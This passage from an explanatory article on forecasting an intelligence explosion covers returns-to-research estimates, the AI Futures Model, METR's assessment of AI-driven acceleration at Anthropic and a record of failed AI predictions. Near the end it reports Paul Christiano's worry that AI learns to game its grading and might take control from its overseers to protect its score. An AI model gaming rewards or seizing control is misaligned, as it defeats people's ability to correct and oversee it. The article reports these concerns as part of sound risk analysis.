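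The largest doubt is whether AI researchers would have enough computing power to test their ideas, since a software feedback loop doesn't supply more of it. Suppose a formula for research effort gives computing power two thirds of the weight and labour one third. Doubling the labour alone then raises effective research effort by only 26%, which cuts r to about a third of its value. Even an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 0.6. Ho and Whitfill consider a version like this, in which r is below 1.

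Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses another formula, under which even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. This limit would rule out a blow-up but still allow a year's progress in twelve days. The article quotes researchers at Epoch AI who knew of no good estimate of how strongly research depends on having both experiments and ideas.

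### When improvements arrive at random

Even if we knew r exactly, we couldn't predict exactly when each research improvement would arrive. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) modifies the equation from Chan and colleagues so that improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies the software's quality by a fixed amount, and better software makes the next one likely to come sooner. The model replaces the single blow-up date with a probability distribution, but the blow-up is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

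Suppose each improvement doubles the software's quality. The first takes 4.5 months on average, the second 3.4, the third 2.6, and so on. The averages for the whole series add up to 19 months, but any one improvement could take much less or much more time than its average. There is a 5% chance that the blow-up comes within about 10 months and a 5% chance that it takes more than about 32.

Li and colleagues' results for the same ε of 0.39 show that the spread depends on the size of the improvements. All waits are in months.

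| Each improvement raises quality by | Average wait | 5% chance of a wait shorter than | 5% chance of a wait longer than | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 | Practically none |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold increase) | 25.2 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 20% |

Good and bad luck largely cancel out if progress consists of many small improvements, but if it consists of a few breakthroughs, a delay to one of them can add months. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, and it isn't even clear what should count as one improvement.

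Li and colleagues say that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development. The model leaves out limits on computing power and data, and it holds ε constant. It is still useful for identifying which kinds of uncertainty matter most.

### Why the date stays uncertain until the end

In this model, the forecast's error in months shrinks as the singularity approaches, but it stays the same relative to the average time left. If each improvement doubles the software's quality, the average time left is always 4.2 times the expected wait for the next improvement, and the 5% and 95% points are always 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait.

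| Expected wait for the next improvement | Average time left | Range from the 5% to the 95% point |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 10 to 32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |

The range for the time left gets shorter with each improvement, but its upper end is always 3.3 times its lower end. The ratio stays fixed because, after each improvement, the process repeats the same pattern at a faster rate. The next wait always makes up about 24% of the average time left, so luck in that wait matters as much near the end as at the start.

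This makes it hard to prepare at the last minute. Li and colleagues calculate that someone who needs twelve months to respond, and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time, has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. In their example, the expected wait is only 4.5 months when AI takes over the research, so that person would have to start before then.

The result assumes that the forecaster already knows r and the other constants. A real forecaster would learn more about them over time, which could make the forecast more accurate in relative terms too.

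### Why doubt about r matters more

The blow-up date is extremely sensitive to r when r is close to 1. In the smooth version of the model, without random arrivals, halving ε doubles the wait for a given initial growth rate. With β at 1.01 and an initial growth rate of one doubling per 4.5 months, the wait is about six months if r is 2, more than five years if r is 1.1, and 54 years if r is 1.01. A forecaster would have to measure r to within about 0.01 to distinguish the 54-year case from one with no blow-up.

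Li and colleagues fitted a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to the first of the three intervals for r, 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

The average wait is infinite, even though every individual wait is finite. For long waits, the chance of waiting more than *t* months is about 8.7 divided by *t*. The chance of waiting between *t* and 2*t* months is therefore about 4.3 divided by *t*, and each of those waits lasts at least *t* months. Waits between 100 and 200 months thus add at least 4.3 months to the average, as do waits between 200 and 400 months and every doubling after that, so the total has no limit. The average therefore can't give a date, which is another reason to quote medians.

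The 17-month median also assumes that a blow-up happens, which excludes the 26% chance that r is 1 or less. Including that chance raises the median to about 27 months. The choice of interval matters even more. Applying the same kind of curve to the other two intervals from Ho and Whitfill gives a 51% and a 97% chance that r is above 1. People who agree on the model, the data and the method could still disagree about whether a blow-up is about as likely as not or nearly certain, depending on which subfield they think best represents AI research.

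David Roodman had already published a distribution of blow-up dates in 2020, based on the world economy instead of AI research. He fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. His approach doesn't require measuring r for AI, but it assumes that the long-run pattern still holds. World output grew faster in the 1960s than in any decade since, so his curve has the same weakness as von Foerster's.

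### How a delay prevents the blow-up

All these dates assume that better software starts helping with research immediately. But a company first has to train a new system, test it and put it to work, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

Li and colleagues added a fixed delay to the smooth model and proved that the blow-up disappears, however large r is. Suppose the delay is three months. The AI systems doing research between January and March are then the ones that existed between October and December. Their number is finite, so they can make only a finite amount of progress by the end of March. The same is true of every later three-month period. Only finitely many of these periods fit before any given date, so total progress by that date is finite.

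Growth can still be enormous. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every six months. Software that was a thousand times better than at the start would be about a million times better six months later, and a trillion times better six months after that. A forecaster could no longer calculate a blow-up date, but people living through this growth might not notice how it differed from a blow-up.

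Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers what happens if the delay can shrink. He defines the *generation time* as the time needed to go around the loop once. In a simple example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years and then run twice as fast themselves. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. Ord proves that, however large the improvement per trip around the loop, a blow-up requires generation times to shrink towards zero so fast that their sum is finite.

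He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, and better chip-making machines take decades to develop. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over from people, settle at a fast but constant percentage rate, and then level off near some limit. That sequence has no blow-up date, so a forecaster would have to choose some level of capability and date that instead, as with Kurzweil's 2045.

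The date also depends on how people use their AI researchers. In Li and colleagues' smooth model, permanently assigning half of the AI researchers to other work, such as safety research, makes the wait for the blow-up about 2.6 times as long. If the share assigned to other work keeps rising, reaching 47% when the software is ten times better and 85% when it is a thousand times better, growth becomes exponential and the blow-up never happens.

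### Could anyone see it coming?

Forecasters might not need a date if they could recognise the start of an explosion. Li and colleagues tested this with an idealised observer who sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if an explosion were under way. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

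| Each improvement raises quality by | Improvements the observer needs to see | Average time this takes | Time then left before the blow-up (5% to 95% points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| 900% (a tenfold increase) | 5 | 24.9 months | 2 to 19 days |

The observer gets most of a year's warning if progress comes in small steps, but if it comes in doublings, the observer can't be sure until progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

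Real observers would need longer. They don't know how strong the acceleration would be, and Li and colleagues show that no fixed number of observations is enough unless observers set a minimum strength to detect. They also don't see improvements directly. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an AI model had produced, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting manuscripts as ideas would have had to revise the count, and even a correct proof might not improve the next AI system.

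Observers may also mistake accelerating growth for the start of an explosion. In Ord's example, a capability measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. A quantity can keep growing in that pattern forever and remain finite at every date. He argues that without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because growth could become faster or slower outside that period. An r measured above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, but not much when the measurements are rough and r is close to 1.

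Nordhaus's tests of productivity and income shares would probably show an explosion even later, so they suit a slow explosion better than a fast one. If r were 1.1 and the loop took five years to run away, economists could collect several years of data. If r were 1.39, the explosion could be over before they had two years of data. The lack of decisive evidence in the Stanford lab's July 2026 update therefore counts more against a slow explosion that began years ago than against a fast one that is about to begin.

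Better information might come from inside AI companies, some of which already publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help economists estimate r. Ord suggests that companies also report their generation times. These reports would narrow the range of models that fit the evidence, though they wouldn't give a date.

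### Are the growth assumptions plausible?

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a 2022 working paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that an intelligence explosion requires implausible growth. Thorstad discusses a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He thinks such extraordinary claims need a great deal of evidence and should be considered very unlikely without it. A forecaster who agreed would put nearly all the probability on "never", whatever median wait the model gave.

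Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up with Moore's law only by increasing their research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad sees no reason why AI research should be an exception, and he points out that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't make the remaining problems easier.

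He is right that ideas get harder to find, but the returns ratio already allows for this through β. Research effort has to grow fast enough to compensate, and his example of chips suggests that it can. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings, so r is about 5, far above 1. This figure is generous, because the extra effort included equipment as well as labour, and a feedback loop in chips would also have to wait for new factories. But r can clearly be above 1 even when research productivity is declining.

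*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the effort that AI systems could contribute grows about 25-fold. The paper describes this as more than 500 times as fast, which is correct for annual percentages. The ratio of doubling times is about 80, since human effort doubles about every eighteen years and AI effort about every two and a half months. Some of the growth in AI effort comes from companies buying more chips, which they can't keep doing at the same rate forever.

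Thorstad's second argument is that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong argument against a blow-up but a weaker one against the claim that AI could transform the world quickly, because research that ran ten times as fast would produce a decade's progress every year. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation.

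The evidence since 2022 partly meets Thorstad's demand. Researchers now have estimates of r, and most of the central ones are above 1. However, they rest on a few years of data from a period when computing power was also growing fast, and economists have mainly tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year. The estimates also concern software efficiency. Nine doublings of efficiency let a company run 512 times as many AI researchers, but those researchers need not be any more intelligent than before, so Ord calls this a labour explosion.

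Thorstad also stresses that the growth has to last. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because computers have physical limits, and they don't know how much progress is possible before then. If r stayed at 1.39 for six doublings and then dropped sharply, the software would become 64 times as efficient in about fifteen months. Progress would reach five times its original pace by then, before slowing down. There would be no blow-up date, and people could reasonably disagree about whether there had been an intelligence explosion.

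## How are arrival dates for superhuman AI estimated now?

Forecasters in late 2026 usually estimate when AI will take over AI research by measuring how well AI systems do some part of the work, deciding what level would amount to full automation, and extending the trend to that level. Kurzweil reached 2045 in much the same way, but he measured computing power. Skill at programming and research is more relevant to the forecast but harder to measure.

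The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released one of the most detailed models of this kind, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025 and has revised it since. The first milestone in the model is an *automated coder*, an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. After that come a *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally superintelligence.

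The first two definitions depend on what a company would choose, and no company is likely to test this by firing its staff. Even people with full access to the company might disagree for months about whether it had reached either milestone.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company can double it by training with twice as much computing power, or by finding software that gets the same result from half as much. The inputs include forecasts of how fast companies will add computing power and researchers. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at research, which speeds up the search for better software.

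The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** AI writes more and more of the code, so researchers can set up experiments faster. This stage ends with the automated coder.
2. **Automating research taste.** *Research taste* is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly it improves, and how often researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. It ends with the superhuman AI researcher.
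3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI now improves itself without human help. Progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is the same contest that the returns ratio measures. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months. In others the explosion fizzles out, and further progress has to wait for more computers.

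To get a distribution of dates, modelers give each uncertain quantity a range of values. A computer repeatedly picks one value from each range, runs the model forward and records when each milestone arrives. If half of the simulated histories contain an automated coder by January 2029, the model's median date for that milestone is January 2029.

The spread of dates reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the equations are wrong. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the input values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

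### Which time horizon would mean full automation?

The original model relied on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes 50% of the time. An AI with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

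*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public systems now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

To get a date from this trend, forecasters have to choose a horizon that counts as full automation. Starting from 27 hours, AI would reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027, a working year (2,000 hours) around October 2028, and a forty-year career (80,000 hours) around May 2030. It is unclear which of these an automated coder would need. Programmers divide a year's project into pieces that take days, so perhaps a month is enough. But somebody also has to decide on the pieces and notice when they don't fit together, and succeeding half the time might not be good enough for that.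 In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called the difficulty of choosing a horizon a huge weakness of the method and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. An infinite horizon is less strange than the infinity in a blow-up equation, because it only means that the AI no longer gets worse, compared with people, as tasks get longer. Forecasters who expect the curve to bend upwards soon can get much earlier dates from the same measurements.

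Measurement errors affect the estimated date less than the choice between a working month and a career as the target horizon, which moves it by more than two and a half years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data because METR had treated the human completion times as exact. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace that would shift the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

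### How much faster does AI make programmers?

In August, the AI Futures Project switched its main measure to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extend the trend in uplift minus 1. If the uplift today is *u*, the automated coder needs an uplift of *U*, and the excess over 1 doubles every *D* months, then the wait is

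*D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that *u* was 2, *D* was 5 months and *U* was 20. With these values, the excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| AI speeds up coding 1.04-fold today | April 2030 |
| AI speeds up coding fourfold today | September 2027 |
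| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Proponents of this method prefer it because the choice of threshold affects the date less than it does with time horizons. But the date is sensitive to the present uplift, which nobody knows very well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees' answers averaged 4.

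Surveys like this may be poor evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it difficult to judge how much AI speeds them up. The AI Futures Project replied to this kind of worry by arguing that if employees always exaggerate by the same factor, their answers can still show how fast the uplift is growing. That is partly right, but the trend starts from the median answer in a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and ends at a geometric mean from a later survey. The growth may partly reflect changes in who answered and how the company averaged the answers.

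The third measure is revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The forecast extends this relationship and uses a guess of how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. Kokotajlo guessed the thresholds for all three methods. He did so without calculating the results, but someone who expects automation in 2028 may well find thresholds that lead to that date plausible. The paper acknowledges this possible bias.

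### What the forecasters change afterwards

Each author chooses their own inputs, runs the model, and then adjusts the result for whatever they think it leaves out. Their August forecasts for the automated coder differed widely.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
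| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He also thought the slowest takeoffs were too slow because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production, so he capped takeoff length at two, five or ten years in some of the simulations. In a quarter of them, he set a minimum of six months in case some research steps can't be sped up. These corrections are sensible, but a three-year cap or a twelve-month minimum would have been about as defensible.

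Lifland forecast a later date than the model did because of its "unknown model limitations and mistakes". The group's previous model gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he was glad he had moved his own forecast to 2030.

The group also chose its best-known date before finishing its calculations. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, depicts AI companies reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's impression at the time was that AI was already good at most things except long projects. The group finished its timeline forecast late in the process, when moving the story to another year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so it mainly used the forecast to explain its reasoning.

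### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The evidence changed in November 2026, after a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, at least on tasks with clear goals. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the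 rates as about 15 points a year before and 29 after.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included systems from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their AI more closely to the tests.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check the reasons for this guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. The 80% figure is the judgement of a few well-placed people, not a measurement, but an outsider who trusts METR has good reason to take it seriously.

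### The November forecast

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined these two figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimating that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same result. If AI's share of a doubling in speed is 80%, its effect is a factor of 1.8 when the causes are added and 1.74 when they are multiplied. Using METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 in place of the doubling, multiplying gives 1.2 to 2.4. Using the 1.4 for all developers gives 1.3.

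The AI Futures Model had made this look unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the fastest progress, fewer than 4% of simulated histories had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. The forecasters therefore tried several simpler methods alongside the model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
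| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, assuming an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

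When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may have been unlucky or it may be wrong. The last method, which gives the earliest date, assumes bad luck because it keeps only the matching simulations. If the equations are wrong, the few simulations that match in November 2026 could still go wrong in December. The authors looked for faults in the model but could not firmly identify them. They also found that the dates became later when they kept only the simulations that had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well.

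The matching histories depend heavily on research taste. In the typical one, AI had caught up with the median human researcher by September 2026. The evidence on this is mixed. In August, Halstead cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But in its November tests, METR also gave AI systems more open-ended work, including designing new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate next is probably more like designing an evaluation than answering a question with a known answer.

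The extrapolation of Anthropic's figures has a different weakness. In September, the company reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of its research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A share can't exceed 100%, so the trend must eventually flatten, and the last few percent may be the parts of research that are hardest for AI.

Every author of the update thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their probabilities that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so they can't be scored if companies and governments slow it substantially, as the authors urged.

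Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thought people were reacting too strongly to METR's report, since AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

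### Did AI cause the speed-up?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

AI progress comes from more computing power for training and from better software. If the two normally contribute equally and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Better software requires labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays on its old trend, tripling the pace of software improvement takes about nine times as much labour, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research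 uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up close to tenfold. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, the figure reached twelvefold in October 2026. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first accepted this reasoning, but changed his mind after considering what such a speed-up would imply. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that if AI made every researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its computing power for experiments than give up its best AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

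OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up factor of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster. He expects the true effect to be larger, but not by much.

Asking this is better than asking people how many times faster they work, because it makes them consider what they would lose. But GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, so the answers leave out the help it gave. The answers also come from a different company. The comparison makes a tenfold speed-up at Anthropic harder to believe, but it doesn't show that the true figure there is 1.3.

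Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration is computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but it didn't rule out computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli estimates that doubling this computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no more help from AI.

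A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute about 44% of the acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli's own estimate is also below half.

The difference between AI's direct effect and the effect of extra computers matters to a forecaster, even if AI also deserves credit for the computers because the company bought them in response to it. A company can quickly move computers from other work to experiments, but once it has none left to move, it has to wait for new ones. An acceleration that depended on such a move could fade in 2027.

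Davidson, who built the simple feedback model in the table, starts from the opposite premise, writing in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that only labour has accelerated, not computing power. If so, the doubling is strong evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping. Tadepalli infers that Anthropic must have expanded its experiments, because it would have been foolish not to, but he has no figures. Anthropic could settle the matter, and it has begun to publish measurements of how it divides its computing power, but a snapshot can't show how the division has changed.

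Davidson thinks the report supports an early date more strongly than it supports an explosion, even if he is right about the cause. AI is better at research than he had thought and is improving faster, so full automation is probably closer. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns ratio, and a shortage of computing power could still appear later. He expects automation to make progress two or three times as fast even without an explosion.

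Tadepalli also notes that he and many others had thought OpenAI and Anthropic were pulling ahead of Google DeepMind because they had better AI to do their research, but that DeepMind's new Gemini models have since narrowed the gap. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the company with the best AI for research will win the race, because outsiders can compare only released models.

### From AI research to everything else

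Tadepalli's most important objection is to the last step in the forecast. METR studied how quickly AI is taking over AI research, and the AI Futures Project used the results to forecast when AI will match top experts at nearly everything. Many people who expect superintelligence to take decades could accept all of METR's findings, because they think the delay will come from outside AI research, for example because AI needs data from fields where data are slow to collect. A superhuman AI researcher could take only an afternoon to design a better way for AI to learn medicine, but it would still have to wait two years for data from a trial that follows patients for that long.

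Mowshowitz expects the step to be quick, because a company with a superhuman AI researcher can use it to build AI that is better at other things. The AI researcher might, for instance, invent methods that learn from much less data. Nobody has observed this step, so neither side has much direct evidence. Tadepalli finds a delay plausible but says he hasn't studied the question enough to estimate its length. The AI Futures Project calls its model's translation from research skill to general ability "very rough". The 35% to 65% estimate therefore depends much more on judgement than the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher does.

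Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, gave talks and an interview in November 2026 in which he predicted very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. He called for a pause until people are much better at controlling AI and keeping it secure. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

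He worries that training rewards AI for getting high scores, which is not always the same as helping people, and that AI is learning to game the grading. An AI that has learned to value the score might eventually find that the surest way to keep it high is to take control from the people who set it.

Christiano's two statements are compatible because an event can be possible within a year but become likely only later. He gave no probability for either period in these remarks. For a takeover to happen, a capable AI must also seek control, either for its own sake or as a means to another goal, and people must fail to stop it. Measurements of time horizons and coding speed provide little evidence about either condition, so someone could accept all of the AI Futures Project's dates and still think a takeover unlikely. Mowshowitz, who shares most of Christiano's concerns, considered it realistic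 but unlikely that people would lose control of the future during 2027.

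## How have dated predictions of human-level AI turned out?

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and it has not arrived by any of the dates that have passed so far. That record gives some reason to doubt forecasts of 2027 or 2030, but in recent years AI has also reached particular milestones long before forecasters expected.

### The early predictions

The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many of the best-known failed predictions. In one, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do".

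| Forecaster | Year | What would happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 1968 |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine ("more probable than not") | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 |
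| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers have humanlike abilities | About 2010 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2001 | Self-improving AI "goes critical" | 2020, but probably 2008 or 2010 |

Of the events predicted in the table, only the chess one has clearly happened. Simon and Newell said it would happen within ten years, but it took 39.

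Some of these failures are worse than others. A common way to grade a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Simon gave no probability, but if he meant 100%, he scores 1. Good said only that the probability was above 50%. If he meant 55%, he scores about 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50%.

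Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, may never have made the 1970 prediction. The journalist Brad Darrach attributed it to him in *Life* magazine, but Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him, so a fair scorer would leave it out. The 1967 prediction gave its deadline as a generation, which somebody had to interpret as thirty years.

Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and extended the trend in computing power to that level. According to the AI Futures Project, he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The group still thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, because Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used it in about 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. This judgement compares their predictions with others from the time, since the actual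 date is still unknown.

Other predictions have no fixed deadline because they count from an event that hasn't happened. In Ray Solomonoff's example from 1985, computers become infinitely fast four years after AI takes over improving them. Yudkowsky used similar arithmetic in 1996. The archive lists his version as a prediction that failed in 2021, but the passage it quotes gives no calendar date and starts the countdown only when AIs "reach human equivalence".

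### Has Vinge's prediction failed?

The archive also lists Vinge's 1993 prediction, which had a deadline of 2023, as a failure. Vinge published more than one version of his essay, and whether he was wrong depends on which sentence is treated as the prediction.

| What Vinge wrote in 1993 | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within thirty years, people will have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Arguable |
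| The creation of greater-than-human intelligence will occur "during the next thirty years" | 2023 | Failed |
| He will be surprised if it occurs before 2005 | 2005 | Correct |
| He will be surprised if it occurs after 2030 | 2030 | Open |

In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The second prediction clearly hasn't come true, but the first is the hardest to score. AI companies in 2023 had fast chips and effective ways of training AI. Somebody could argue that these were the means Vinge predicted if superhuman AI turns out to need only more of the same, but not if it needs a new idea.

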